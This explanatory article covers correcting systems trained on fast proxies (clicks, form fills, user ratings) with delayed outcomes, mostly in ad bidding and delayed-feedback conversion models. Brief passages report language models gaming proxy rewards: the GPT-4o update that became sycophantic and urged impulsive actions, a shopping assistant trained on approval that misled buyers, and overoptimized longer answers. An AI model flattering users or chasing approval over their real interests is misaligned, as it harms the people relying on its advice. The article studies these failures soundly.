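# Correcting Optimizers Trained on Fast Proxy Signals with Delayed Real Outcomes

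## What is a fast proxy, and what does it mean to correct it with a later outcome?

A fast proxy is a signal that arrives soon after an automated system acts, and that engineers use to train the system in place of the result its owner wants. Advertising systems learn from clicks and form fills, recommender systems from clicks and plays, and language models from people's ratings of their answers. The wanted result, such as a sale, a listening habit or advice that turns out well, often takes weeks or months to show. The outcome is a later measurement that tracks this result more closely than the proxy does. Correcting the proxy means using the outcomes that have arrived so far to change how the system acts next.

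### The loop

Advertising, recommendation and language model training share one loop, which can be described in the notation of *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026). The system receives a context x, such as a search query, a listener or a prompt, and uses a rule, called its policy, to pick an action a, such as a bid, a podcast or an answer. A proxy r(x, a) arrives within seconds or days. The outcome Y(x, a) arrives after a delay d, though for many actions nothing informative ever comes. New contexts keep arriving, so engineers have to update the policy before they know how its earlier choices turned out. At n decisions a day and a delay of d days, the system makes n × d decisions before the outcome of the first one arrives. Training optimizes the policy for the highest average r, although the owner wants the highest average Y.

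In advertising, someone might click an ad, fill in a form, and sign a contract with a salesperson weeks later. Google's *About offline conversion imports* explains how the advertiser can store the click's ID with the lead and send it to Google once the contract is signed, so that Google Ads can attribute the sale to the click.

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a Spotify listener who searches for "podcast", finds a show among the recommendations and is still listening to it 60 days later. The first stream is the proxy, and the continued listening is the outcome.

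A language model can win approval for advice that proves wrong. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on simulated users' ratings at the end of the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulation of the purchase's outcome. They recruited 200 people to shop with one or the other. On a five-point scale, the two assistants earned almost the same rating at first, 3.74 and 3.69. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the rating of the assistant trained on immediate approval fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second. This was a role-play in which buyers learned the outcome minutes later, so it isolates the gap between approval and good advice but doesn't test a real delay.

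### Two keywords

Suppose an advertiser spends $1,000 on each of two search keywords.

| | Keyword A | Keyword B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Leads (form fills) | 50 | 20 |
| Sales | 1 | 4 |
| Cost per lead | $20 | $50 |
| Cost per sale | $1,000 | $250 |
| Sales per lead | 2% | 20% |

A is cheaper per lead, but B is cheaper per sale. A bidding system that learns only from form fills will move the budget towards A. If it moves the whole budget and the rates hold at the higher spend, the advertiser gets 100 leads and 2 sales for $2,000 instead of 70 leads and 5 sales. The report on leads shows a 43% improvement, although sales fell by 60%.

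In the example, form fills help predict who will buy. Every buyer filled in the form, so under either keyword, a person who has filled it in is more likely to buy than one who has not. The problem arises only when someone uses form fills to choose between keywords.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Selecting hard on a proxy also selects for whatever makes the proxy differ from the outcome. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with basketball skill, but the team will end up with people who stand out mainly for their height.

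Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from the simplest version, in which the proxy equals the goal plus random error: r = Y + e. A very high r usually means a high Y and also a lucky e. If Y and e are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected outcome for a given proxy score is

E[Y | r] = r × var(Y) / (var(Y) + var(e)).

With equal variances, an action that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected outcome of 2, and the other 2 is error. The highest-scoring action tends to fall short of its score, but it is still the right pick because a higher r always means a higher expected Y. In this model, Goodhart's law makes the owner's forecasts somewhat less accurate but does no other harm.

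*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that whether optimizing a proxy harms the goal depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If extreme errors are common enough, with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's own, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and pushing the proxy further lowers the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant add mechanisms that do not depend on chance. Selection can push the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. An action can also raise the proxy without improving the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Training on length then produces longer answers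 but not better ones. Other people can also game the measure, as an agency would if an advertiser paid it for every completed form. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy score still rises while the outcome falls.

The two keywords are a case of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, where a proxy is positively correlated with the outcome across people but negatively correlated with it across actions. Lee and colleagues simulated a case in which the proxy's correlation with the outcome was +0.77 across individual cases and −1.0 across the available actions. The policy that maximized the proxy did 50% worse than choosing at random. They also found the pattern in a marketplace that sends push notifications to get conversions within 30 days. Its reward was a same-day signal that predicted conversion well enough for individual users but favoured the messages that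 converted worst, with a correlation of about −0.8 across messages. Because there were only five messages, the researchers treat this result as more a warning sign than a measurement. The main evidence is the simulation, which shows that a high correlation across users is no evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became so sycophantic that it validated doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that small-scale A/B tests before launch had looked good. Those tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are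 also fast proxies, so they were poorly suited to catching a fault in one. It is unclear how much the thumbs reward contributed, because OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes combined to cause the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Delay, sparsity and noise

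A proxy is needed only when outcomes are delayed, scarce or inexact. Each of these problems can occur without the others, and they have different remedies.

Delay is the time between an action and its outcome. If contracts take 60 days to sign, then on day 30 the sales row of the table shows zero for both keywords, whatever the advertiser has spent. Lee and colleagues simulated delays of 0, 7 and 14 days in the training signal. Learning started late by the exact length of the delay, and with 14 days the system had not settled on a good policy by the end of a 60-day window. Extra traffic does not shorten the delay. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) make this point about new podcasts at Spotify, where the measure of interest takes 60 days of engagement to observe, however many people are recommended the show. They also observe that some information usually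 arrives during the delay. Each day that a listener comes back, or a customer fails to reply, makes the final result easier to predict.

Sparsity means that only a small share of actions ever receives an informative outcome. To isolate its effect, Lee and colleagues compared two rewards that had the same best action, one visible on every event and the other on 10% of events. A model trained on the whole log at once found the best policy with either reward. When they replayed the log step by step, as in a live system, the denser reward was ahead by as much as 50 percentage points before the two converged. More traffic does help with sparsity, since ten times as many events would give the sparse reward as many observations as the dense one had.

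Noise is variation or error in the recorded outcome that the action did not cause. For a streaming subscription, it is almost the only problem with the outcome. Netflix knows at the end of an experiment whether each member has stayed, so the outcome is neither missing nor late. But Chou (2026) explains in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* that most changes to such a product move retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect. The keywords have this problem too. If A and B were equally good at producing sales, five sales would split four to one or worse in three cases out of eight. A split of 50 leads to 20 between equally good keywords would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. The advertiser therefore has strong evidence about form fills and weak evidence about sales, which is a large part of why people keep training on form fills.

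### Four uses of an outcome

The most direct correction uses outcomes as training labels. The model learns to predict Y, here the chance that a click leads to a sale, and the policy acts on that prediction. All three limits then apply in full. If a click from yesterday will lead to a sale next month, the data records it as a failure for now, and this is called an immature label. *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising recommendation, describes one line of research that corrects these labels and another that estimates the eventual outcome from early behaviour.

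A second use keeps the proxy and recalibrates it. The engineer collects a modest number of cases with both r and Y, fits a function f(r) that converts a proxy score into an expected outcome, and applies it everywhere. For the two keywords, 5 sales from 70 leads make a lead worth 0.071 sales, which predicts 3.6 sales for A and 1.4 for B. The predicted total is correct, but A still wrongly ranks above B, because multiplying every lead by the same number cannot change which keyword has more leads. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports the same limit for language models that grade other models' answers. A recalibration that always maps higher scores to higher values moved the judge's agreement with the true direction of a comparison from 66.3% to 66.5%. Adding more inputs lowered agreement to 58.8%, because the fitted model picked up patterns that did not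 generalize. Giving each keyword its own conversion rate would put B ahead, but those rates would be based on only one sale for A and four for B.

Recalibration can do better when comparing the average quality of two systems, because a curved f can reverse the order of two averages even though it never reverses the order of two individual scores. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recalibrated a cheap judge this way, with response length as an optional extra input. With expensive labels on 5% of cases, they ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. Those labels came from GPT-5, so the result shows agreement with a stronger judge, not with later outcomes for users.

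Outcomes can also show which proxy to use. An advertiser might stop counting form fills and count leads that a salesperson has checked, which Google's *About qualified leads and converted leads* calls qualified leads. If 5 of A's leads and 12 of B's passed the check, the cost per qualified lead would be $200 for A and $83 for B, so B would look better on this faster signal, as it does on sales. Companies that run many experiments can choose a proxy statistically. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and D'Amour, 2023) combines several short-term metrics according to how well the effects on them tracked long-term effects in earlier tests. A good proxy responds measurably to a change and also predicts the long-term result, but *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) explains that metrics strong in one respect tend to be weaker in the other. Tripuraneni and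 colleagues found that the best proxy depends on how noisy the experiment is. Chou extends this idea with a weighted average of the estimated effects on the proxy and the outcome, in which the outcome's weight approaches one as the experiment grows.

Finally, a team can hold outcomes back from training and use them to audit the system. Landesberg and Narayan draw a small fresh sample of labels for every new system and test whether the average of Y − f(r) is zero. Their recalibrated judge passed for three ordinary variants and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose answers it overrated by 0.31 on average. An audit improves the system only if someone acts on the result. It is useful because its outcomes are independent of training, so a team that later trains on them will need new ones for the next check.

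### The outcome is a measurement too

All four uses treat Y as the standard, but Y is an outcome that somebody chose to record, and it can differ from the result they want. In Google's system, a converted lead can be a completed sale or any other step that the advertiser defines as a conversion. A recorded sale may end in a refund, or come from a customer who would have bought without the ad. The gap between Y and the wanted result is wider when that result is a person's well-being. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that language model providers should offer a mode optimized for long-term well-being, and warn that retention targets reward continued use even when a person would be better off using the model less. An assistant could do well on a 60-day retention measure because its users had come to depend on it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues would prefer to measure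 regret, progress towards goals and the state of people's relationships, though they accept that such measures come late and are hard to collect at scale.

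## How do advertisers send eventual sales back to automated bidding?

Google's offline conversion import credits a later sale to an ad click, so automated bidding can learn from sales instead of form fills. It works only if the advertiser keeps a record linking the click to the customer and the sale happens within Google's time limits.

### From the click to the upload

Google gives every ad click a unique code, the Google Click ID (GCLID). The advertiser's website saves this code with whatever the person enters in the lead form. Companies usually keep both in a customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database salespeople use to track leads, but according to Google's *Offline conversion imports FAQs*, a spreadsheet also works.

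When the lead signs a contract, the advertiser uploads the click ID, the name of the conversion (for example "closed deal"), the time and, optionally, a monetary value. Google looks up the click ID and credits the sale to the ad and keyword behind the click. If the same click ID, name and time arrive twice, Google counts them once. It rejects a sale if the click is too old or if the sale is dated before the click, which can happen when the time zone is wrong. Advertisers can upload a file by hand or connect their CRM to upload sales automatically. In June 2026, Google began moving these uploads to a new developer interface, the Data Manager API, and blocking them in the older Google Ads API.

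The click ID can't connect a sale to an ad click if the website fails to save the ID, or if someone clicks on a phone and fills in the form later on a laptop. Google therefore recommends sending hashed contact data as well, a method it calls enhanced conversions for leads. A hash function turns an email address into a string of characters. The same address always gives the same string, but it is hard to work out an unknown address from its string. Code on the lead form sends Google the hash of the person's address, and the advertiser later uploads the sale with a hash of the buyer's address. Google compares this hash with the one from the form and with the hashed addresses of signed-in users who engaged with the ad. The method depends on the person using the same address throughout.

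Google reports that advertisers who sent contact data along with click IDs saw a median of 10% more conversions than those using the standard import. This increase may come from better matching, which adds recorded sales even when actual sales stay the same.

### What the bidding system does with a sale

Smart Bidding is Google's name for a group of strategies that set a separate bid in every ad auction. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* explains that these strategies predict the conversion rate at the moment of the auction before setting the bid. One of them, Target CPA (cost per action), asks the advertiser for the average amount T it wants to pay per conversion. In a simplified version, the system predicts the probability p that a click will lead to a conversion, and bids

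b = p × T.

If the predictions are right and the advertiser never pays more than its bid, the average cost of a conversion is at most T.

The advertiser decides which event p refers to by choosing which conversion types to include in the "Conversions" column of its account, because Smart Bidding optimizes for those. Suppose each of the two keywords from the earlier example received 500 clicks. Keyword A turned 10% of its clicks into form fills and 0.2% into sales, while B turned 4% into form fills and 0.8% into sales. With a target of $25 per form fill, the system would bid $2.50 per click for A and $1.00 for B. With a target of $400 per sale, it would bid $0.80 for A and $3.20 for B. Changing the event in that column therefore reverses the order of the bids, provided the system can estimate rates as low as 0.2%, which is hard when sales are rare.

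### Time limits and waiting periods

Google keeps a click ID for 90 days, but it accepts conversions with contact data, the method it recommends as an upgrade, for only 63 days. A contract signed 75 days after the click therefore needs the click ID. Advertisers can withdraw a conversion or change its value for 55 days after first recording it. If a customer cancels three months after signing, that window has closed, and the sale stays in the bidding system as a success.

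Google asks advertisers to upload all conversions, at least daily if they can and otherwise on a regular schedule. It also advises uploading daily for one to two conversion cycles before adding the new conversion to the "Conversions" column. A conversion cycle is the usual time from click to conversion, so an advertiser whose contracts take 60 days would wait two to four months before bidding for them. If it switched on the first day, the system would be bidding for a conversion that almost no recent click had had time to produce. The lag also makes recent weeks look worse in reports than they will turn out to be, because, as Google's *Display campaign performance fluctuations* explains, an account shows its full spending while conversions can still arrive up to 90 days after the click. Statistical methods can correct for some of the missing sales, but not for sales that Google rejects.

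For sales that take longer than 90 days, Google tells advertisers to upload an earlier event that falls within the limit. A manufacturer whose contracts take six months might report a product demonstration or a qualified lead. That event is still a proxy, and the bidding system never receives data on which of these events led to contracts. The training data also depends on the sales team's standards, so if salespeople start approving weaker leads, the system will bid for more leads like them.

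Advertisers with few sales get similar advice even when their sales arrive on time. *Marvin* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that Google's Ginny Marvin says low-volume accounts can bid on qualified leads and add closed deals as secondary conversions, which the account records but does not bid on. The headline figure is 10 closed deals a month.

Google recommends a separate conversion type for each stage of the sales process, and says advertisers would usually want to bid on only one. Because every buyer has passed through the earlier stages, an advertiser that bid on form fills, qualified leads and sales together would count each buyer three times.

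### Giving each stage a value

A bidding system that counts conversions treats a $500 contract and a $50,000 contract alike. To tell them apart, advertisers can attach a value to each conversion and use a strategy such as Target ROAS (return on ad spend), where the target R is the value wanted per dollar of advertising. The simplified bid becomes

b = E[V | click] / R,

where V is the value that the click eventually brings in. If every sale is worth $2,000 and R is 5, this gives the same bids as before, $0.80 for A and $3.20 for B. The bids change once some sales are worth more than others. Google's *Power More Conversions and Value through Cross-Channel Bid Optimization* encourages advertisers to share actual sales, revenue and profits for this purpose.

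Advertisers can also assign a value to an earlier stage. The simplest estimate is the share of people at that stage who go on to buy, multiplied by the value of a sale. In the keyword example, 70 form fills led to 17 qualified leads and 5 sales, so at $2,000 per sale, a form fill is worth about $143 and a qualified lead about $588.

| Event that carries the value | Value per event | Keyword A | Keyword B |
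|---|---|---|---|
| Form fill | $143 | $7,143 | $2,857 |
| Qualified lead | $588 | $2,941 | $7,059 |
| Sale | $2,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

Every row adds up to $10,000, but values based on form fills still rank the wrong keyword first. Values based on qualified leads rank the keywords correctly but understate the gap between them. Assigning a value to each stage therefore helps only to the extent that the stage separates good leads from bad ones.

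An advertiser could also enter a form fill at $143, then change its value to $588 when the lead qualifies, $2,000 on a sale, or zero if the lead drops out. This would give the system early information without counting any lead twice. Google allows such changes for 55 days, so the last revision for a contract that takes 60 days would come too late. For advertisers who adopt Target ROAS, Google recommends waiting six weeks after including the new values and making sure they can accept spending twice their average daily budget on some days.

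### Learning from stages without bidding on them

When an advertiser bids on one stage of the customer journey, the information from the other stages goes unused. In September 2025, Google disclosed a feature called journey-aware bidding that is meant to use it. PPC Land's *Google unveils journey aware bidding to optimize full customer paths* quotes Google's document as saying that the system learns from the goal the advertiser bids on "in addition to other, non-biddable goals along the user journey". Google planned to run a closed pilot first. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Journey-Aware Bidding, Expands Smart Bidding Exploration & Budget Pacing* (2026) reports that Google announced a beta in May 2026 for Search campaigns that use Target CPA. By November, the feature had a help page and a new name, Search Journey Awareness. *Google Ads Search Journey Awareness Help Document* (Schwartz,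 2026) describes it as still limited to Google Search.

The difference from ordinary bidding on form fills is that the target stays the same. If the advertiser bids on sales, form fills can help predict a sale, but they earn no credit of their own. Google has not disclosed the model, but a simple way to use the early stage would be to split the prediction in two:

P(sale | click) = P(form fill | click) × P(sale | form fill, click).

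The system can estimate the rate of form fills per click from many events, but it needs sales to estimate the rate of sales per form fill. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct rate of sales per click, which is 10% × 2% = 0.2% for keyword A and 4% × 20% = 0.8% for keyword B. But a model with too few sales to tell the keywords apart might use the pooled rate of 7.1% sales per form fill for both. It would then predict 0.71% for A and 0.29% for B, and the system would again favour form fills. The gain depends on how well the model learns which early events lead to sales, and for which clicks.

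Google has published little evidence of how much journey-aware bidding improves results. Google's *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* gives results for two other features, including 27% more unique converting users with Smart Bidding Exploration, but none for journey-aware bidding. The product page, Google's *Journey-aware bidding*, promises better predictions and performance but gives no figures. Advertisers can't easily measure the improvement themselves. Dobler's *Google Ads wertet im Smart Bidding die ganze Kundenreise aus* (2026) points out that, according to Google's help page, the feature has no on/off switch. It uses whatever stages the advertiser imports, so a comparison would mean leaving some of them out.

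### A field experiment on purchases and clicks

The best public evidence that a later signal improves ad delivery comes from Meta. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) describe a one-week experiment in autumn 2021 with more than 70,000 Facebook and Instagram advertisers whose campaigns Meta optimized for purchases. The advertisers' websites or apps contained code that reported purchases to Meta, which used the reports to predict who else would buy. The researchers asked how much worse the same campaigns would do if Meta optimized them for clicks on the ad, the closest event to a purchase that it can see on its own platform.

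For each campaign, the experiment kept optimizing for purchases with 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget, and optimized for clicks with another 5% of each. In each group, a random 10% of users were held out from the campaign's ads. When the campaign won an auction for one of these users, Meta showed the ad that would have appeared if the campaign did not exist. Each group needed its own holdout because optimizing for purchases reaches different people than optimizing for clicks.

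The holdout shows how many people would have bought without the ad. If n people could receive the ads, a share p₁ of them bought, and a share p₀ of the holdout bought, then

cost per incremental customer = spending / (n × (p₁ − p₀)).

The individual experiments were small, with a median of seven buyers in the group that could receive purchase-optimized ads and none in the holdout, so the researchers pooled all 70,909 experiments. They treated each estimate as the campaign's true effect plus a normally distributed error of known size, then found the distribution of true effects that best explained all the estimates together.

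With purchase optimization, the median campaign paid $38.16 per incremental customer. Switching to click optimization lost the median campaign 6.2 incremental customers per $1,000 spent. Applied to the median campaign, this loss raises the cost per incremental customer by 31%, to $49.93. At the median weekly budget of $1,259, the advertiser would get 25 incremental customers instead of 33. The unpooled estimates also favoured purchase optimization, with a larger gap ($23.63 against $36.69), so the statistical method changes only the size of the effect.

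| | Optimized for purchases | Optimized for clicks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All campaigns, during the experiment | $38.16 | $49.93 | 31% |
| All campaigns, six months later | $112.69 | $154.77 | 37% |
| Smaller advertisers | $12.37 | $15.82 | 28% |
| Larger advertisers | $74.06 | $103.03 | 39% |

The six-month figures come from a single week of purchase data from half a year after the experiment. They suggest that Meta had not won the extra customers at the expense of later ones. Wernerfelt and colleagues had no data for the months in between, so they could not tell whether people came back because the product suited them, they had formed a habit or the advertiser had shown them more ads.

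The researchers conclude that smaller advertisers would lose more from the switch, at 17.6 fewer incremental customers per $1,000, against 3.8 fewer for larger advertisers. Larger advertisers lose more in percentage terms, as the table shows, but the researchers prefer the absolute comparison because the percentages divide one median by another.

About 10% of campaigns would have done better optimizing for clicks instead of purchases. The researchers think that optimizing for purchases sometimes finds people who were going to buy anyway, while optimizing for clicks reaches a broader group.

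The paper's result has several limitations. Meta could not see purchases made in physical shops or by people who had opted out of tracking. The researchers had to use a simpler click model than Meta's own. In a separate test, the simpler model's cost per purchase was 10% higher, but adjusting for this left the main result similar. The click model still used some data derived from purchases, so losing all purchase data could do more damage. The main sample covers only campaigns likely to reach the 50 conversions a week that Meta recommends, and 63% of the campaigns fell short of that. Across the full sample, customers cost more to acquire, but the percentage loss was similar. The experiment measures what happens when one advertiser switches, and prices could change if everyone did. Two of the four authors worked for Meta during the research, though Meta could not block publication on the basis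 of the findings.

The researchers tested purchase signals from websites and apps, which reached Meta in real time and in large numbers. They did not test uploaded sales records, which is the largest gap in the evidence for offline conversion import. The experiment supports training on purchases rather than clicks, but an advertiser who uploads four contracts a month, each two months after the click, has no comparable evidence that bidding on them will help.

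### Sales that would have happened anyway

A sale uploaded to Google records that a customer clicked an ad and later bought something, but not whether the ad caused the purchase. Suppose keyword B is the advertiser's own company name. Many people who search for it have already decided to buy, and without the ad they might click the ordinary search result. If three of B's four customers would have bought anyway, B's ads caused only one sale for $1,000, which is no better than A if A's ads also caused its only sale. A bidding system trained on the uploaded sales would still spend four times as much per click on B.

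Attribution rules can also undercredit ads. Last-click attribution gives all the credit for a sale to the last ad the person clicked, if the click came within a set window before the sale, often seven days. It gives no credit to an ad that someone saw and remembered but didn't click, or to one they clicked before the window began.

More data about customers does not reliably solve the problem. *Foundations of Incrementality* (MacIntyre, 2024) describes how researchers tried to reproduce the results of 1,673 randomized Facebook tests without the control groups, using two established statistical methods and more than 5,000 characteristics for each user. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) concludes from such studies that even good observational data and machine learning can fail to recover the causal effect, because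 the user's intentions and the platform's targeting influence both who sees an ad and who buys.

Randomly withholding an ad from some people can measure how many sales it caused, and platforms sell or offer this to advertisers as a lift test. Advertisers can use the result to correct the attributed figures. Meta's *Building a suite of truth* (2026) reviewed 307 lift studies by 54 advertisers and found that rule-based attribution missed a median of 31% of the incremental conversions from Meta's ads, which means multiplying the attributed number by about 1.45 to correct it. Meta has an interest in this result, since it implies that advertisers should value Meta's ads more highly. The bigger technical problem is that a single multiplier raises every campaign's figure by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change.

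Gordon and colleagues instead predict a separate correction for each campaign. They train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on past randomized tests. Each test is one training example, labeled with the number of incremental conversions per dollar, as measured with the control group. The inputs include facts known before the campaign, such as the budget and the industry, and figures available only afterward, such as the click rate and the number of last-click conversions. The platform can then apply the model to campaigns that had no control group.

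Last-click conversions are a biased measure of what an ad caused, but they can still help a model predict it. For example, two campaigns might have 100 last-click conversions each. One was shown to people who had already visited the shop, and the other to strangers. If past randomized tests of similar campaigns showed that 20% of last-click conversions were incremental for previous visitors and 80% for strangers, the model can predict 20 and 80 incremental conversions. The tests provide the causal information, and the biased count helps the model apply it to new campaigns.

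With 2,226 Meta experiments, the model's predictions explained 88% of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar among campaigns it had not seen (R² = 0.88). Seven-day last-click attribution explained 19%. The inputs and the label may share some chance variation because both partly come from the same test group, although the researchers argue that this is unlikely to matter much. The practical gain is smaller than the R² values suggest. The model's predictions differed from the randomized test result on whether a campaign had cleared a given performance threshold in 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for last-click attribution.

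The approach needs many experiments. R² was 0.37 with 50 training experiments and 0.72 with 400, so the approach suits a platform better than a single advertiser. It also depends on new campaigns resembling old ones. R² was 0.72 for advertisers absent from the training data, but predicting results for travel companies from other industries lowered R² by 25 percentage points. Predicting across campaign years lowered it by 21.3 points, so a platform has to continue withholding ads from some people to keep the model accurate.

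Platforms already use such models. According to Gordon and colleagues, two of whom also hold positions at Amazon, Amazon uses a version of their model to calibrate its attribution system. Meta independently developed a similar approach, which it calls incremental attribution. Jon Loomer (2025) describes it as a setting for campaigns with a conversion goal that replaces the usual click and view windows with machine learning models that predict whether an ad caused a conversion. Google writes that it calibrates its data-driven attribution on "incrementality signals", and Smart Bidding uses that attribution.

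These products use the corrected figure to train bidding as well as for measurement, and training is the harder use. Gordon and colleagues tested whether their predictions matched the results of randomized tests. Testing whether bidding on such predictions wins more incremental customers would require an experiment like the one by Wernerfelt and colleagues, with bidding trained on attributed purchases in one group and on predicted incremental purchases in the other.

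## How can a model learn before its labels have arrived?

A model can learn from recent clicks by estimating how many of them will still lead to a sale, or by treating them as failures at first and correcting the labels as sales arrive. Waiting until the labels are final makes them accurate but leaves the model out of date.

### Stale models and immature labels

Suppose 10% of the clicks on an ad lead to a sale, after an average delay of 10 days. Under the delay model described below, 95% of the sales arrive within 30 days. An engineer who waits 30 days has nearly correct labels, but the newest click in the training data is a month old, and the model has learned nothing about ads or products introduced since. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Twitter, where new campaigns kept arriving,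 delaying the model's updates by even five minutes could badly hurt its performance.

If the engineer trains at once, the data labels future buyers as failures. With clicks spread evenly over the last 30 days, only 6.8% have converted so far, so a system that bids in proportion to this rate would bid about a third too little. Immature labels also bias a model against anything new. An equally good ad that started five days ago would show a rate of 2.1%, and the system would bid less than a third as much for it as for the older ad.

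### Modelling the delay

Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) proposed a solution for conversions that can arrive up to a month late. For each click, the model estimates the probability p that the click ever leads to a sale and the rate λ at which eventual buyers convert. It assumes that delays are exponential, so the same fraction of the remaining eventual buyers converts each day. The average delay is then 1/λ, and the share of eventual buyers who have not yet bought after e days is exp(−λe).

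A click that has not converted after e days can come from someone who will never buy, which has probability 1 − p, or from someone who will buy later, which has probability p·exp(−λe). Adding the two gives

P(no sale after e days) = 1 − p + p·exp(−λe).

Suppose a click eventually converts with probability p, after an exponentially distributed delay with rate λ per day. A click that converted after d days then has likelihood p·λ·exp(−λd). Training fits p and λ to maximize the likelihood of the whole click log. Both can depend on the user and the ad, so the model can learn that people take longer to buy a sofa than a pair of socks. After training, the engineer discards the delay part and uses only p.

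Dividing the future buyers by everyone who has not yet bought gives the chance that an unconverted click will still convert:

P(later sale | no sale after e days) = p·exp(−λe) / (1 − p + p·exp(−λe)).

In the example, p is 10% and λ is 0.1 per day. After five days, exp(−0.5) is 0.607, so the chance is 0.0607 / 0.9607, or 6.3%.

| Days since the click | Share of sales that have arrived | Chance that an unconverted click will still convert |
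|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 39% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 63% | 3.9% |
| 30 | 95% | 0.6% |

A day-old click without a sale is hardly any evidence against the ad, while a month-old one is almost a full failure. For clicks spread evenly over 30 days, the average share of sales that have arrived is

1 − (1 − exp(−30λ)) / (30λ) = 0.68.

This is why the raw data shows 6.8%, and dividing 6.8% by 0.68 recovers the true 10%.

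The model needs some old clicks to tell a low conversion rate from a long delay. If 10% of the people who click one ad buy after an average of 10 days, 1.8% of its clicks will have converted after two days. If 20% of the people who click a second ad buy after an average of 20 days, the figure is 1.9%. An advertiser with only two days of data could hardly distinguish the two ads, although the second is worth twice as much. For a new product with a long sales cycle, the delay estimate has to come from similar products.

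Real delays are also often not exponential. Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues write in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021) that delays in Google's advertising data differ by advertiser, have long tails, can change over time and often fit no standard family of distributions. One click can also lead to several conversions, each with its own delay. Yoshikawa and Imai dropped the exponential assumption in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018). *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) estimates a separate probability for each day after the click.

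A more flexible curve doesn't help if the delay changes after training. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out that delay methods often assume delays will follow the same pattern in use as in the training data. Suppose a promotion makes customers buy after 5 days on average instead of 10, while the share of clicks that lead to a sale stays at 10%. By day five, 6.3% of clicks have converted. A model trained on the old delay expects only 39% of eventual sales by then, so it would estimate a final conversion rate of 16%.

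A change in timing can mislead an experiment in the same way. If a notification halves the average delay without causing any extra sales, the group that receives it will have a conversion rate of 6.3% on day five, against 3.9% in the control group. *Uplift Modeling with Delayed Feedback* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates response times and eventual outcomes together when predicting the effect of an action. It reports better estimates than earlier methods on data that included a 14-day A/B test with more than a billion users.

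### Adding late sales to a stream

Chapelle's method requires engineers to store unconverted clicks and revisit them as they age. Ktena and colleagues wanted to avoid this and train on new examples immediately. In their system, every example enters the training stream labelled as a failure. If the outcome arrives later, the system adds a second copy labelled as a success. At Twitter, each example was a video ad shown to a user and the outcome was a click on it, but the arithmetic is the same for sales.

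Of 100 clicks with a conversion rate of 10%, the stream ends up with 100 failures and 10 successes. The observed share of successes is 10 out of 110, or 9.1%. In general, each click contributes one failure and an average of p successes, so the observed share b is

b = p / (1 + p), which gives p = b / (1 − b).

The engineer can let the model learn b and then convert its predictions with the second formula. Alternatively, importance weighting multiplies each example's contribution to training by the ratio of its true frequency to its observed frequency. The weights are 1 + p for a success and (1 − p)(1 + p) for a failure. In the example, 10 successes at 1.1 count as 11 and 100 failures at 0.99 count as 99, so successes again make up 10% of the total.

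The weights depend on p, which is what the model is trying to learn, so Ktena and colleagues use the model's current prediction f instead. They show that the expected gradient is (f − p) times a positive factor. Training therefore moves f toward p, even though the weights are computed from f itself.

These formulas remove the double counting but do not account for sales that have yet to arrive. The five-day-old ad has 21 sales so far from 1,000 clicks, so b / (1 − b) gives 2.1% instead of 10%. An established ad with steady traffic does not have this problem, because late sales from old clicks make up for the sales that today's clicks have yet to produce, but a new ad has no old clicks. The method therefore suits Twitter, where people click within minutes or hours, better than an advertiser whose contracts take 60 days.

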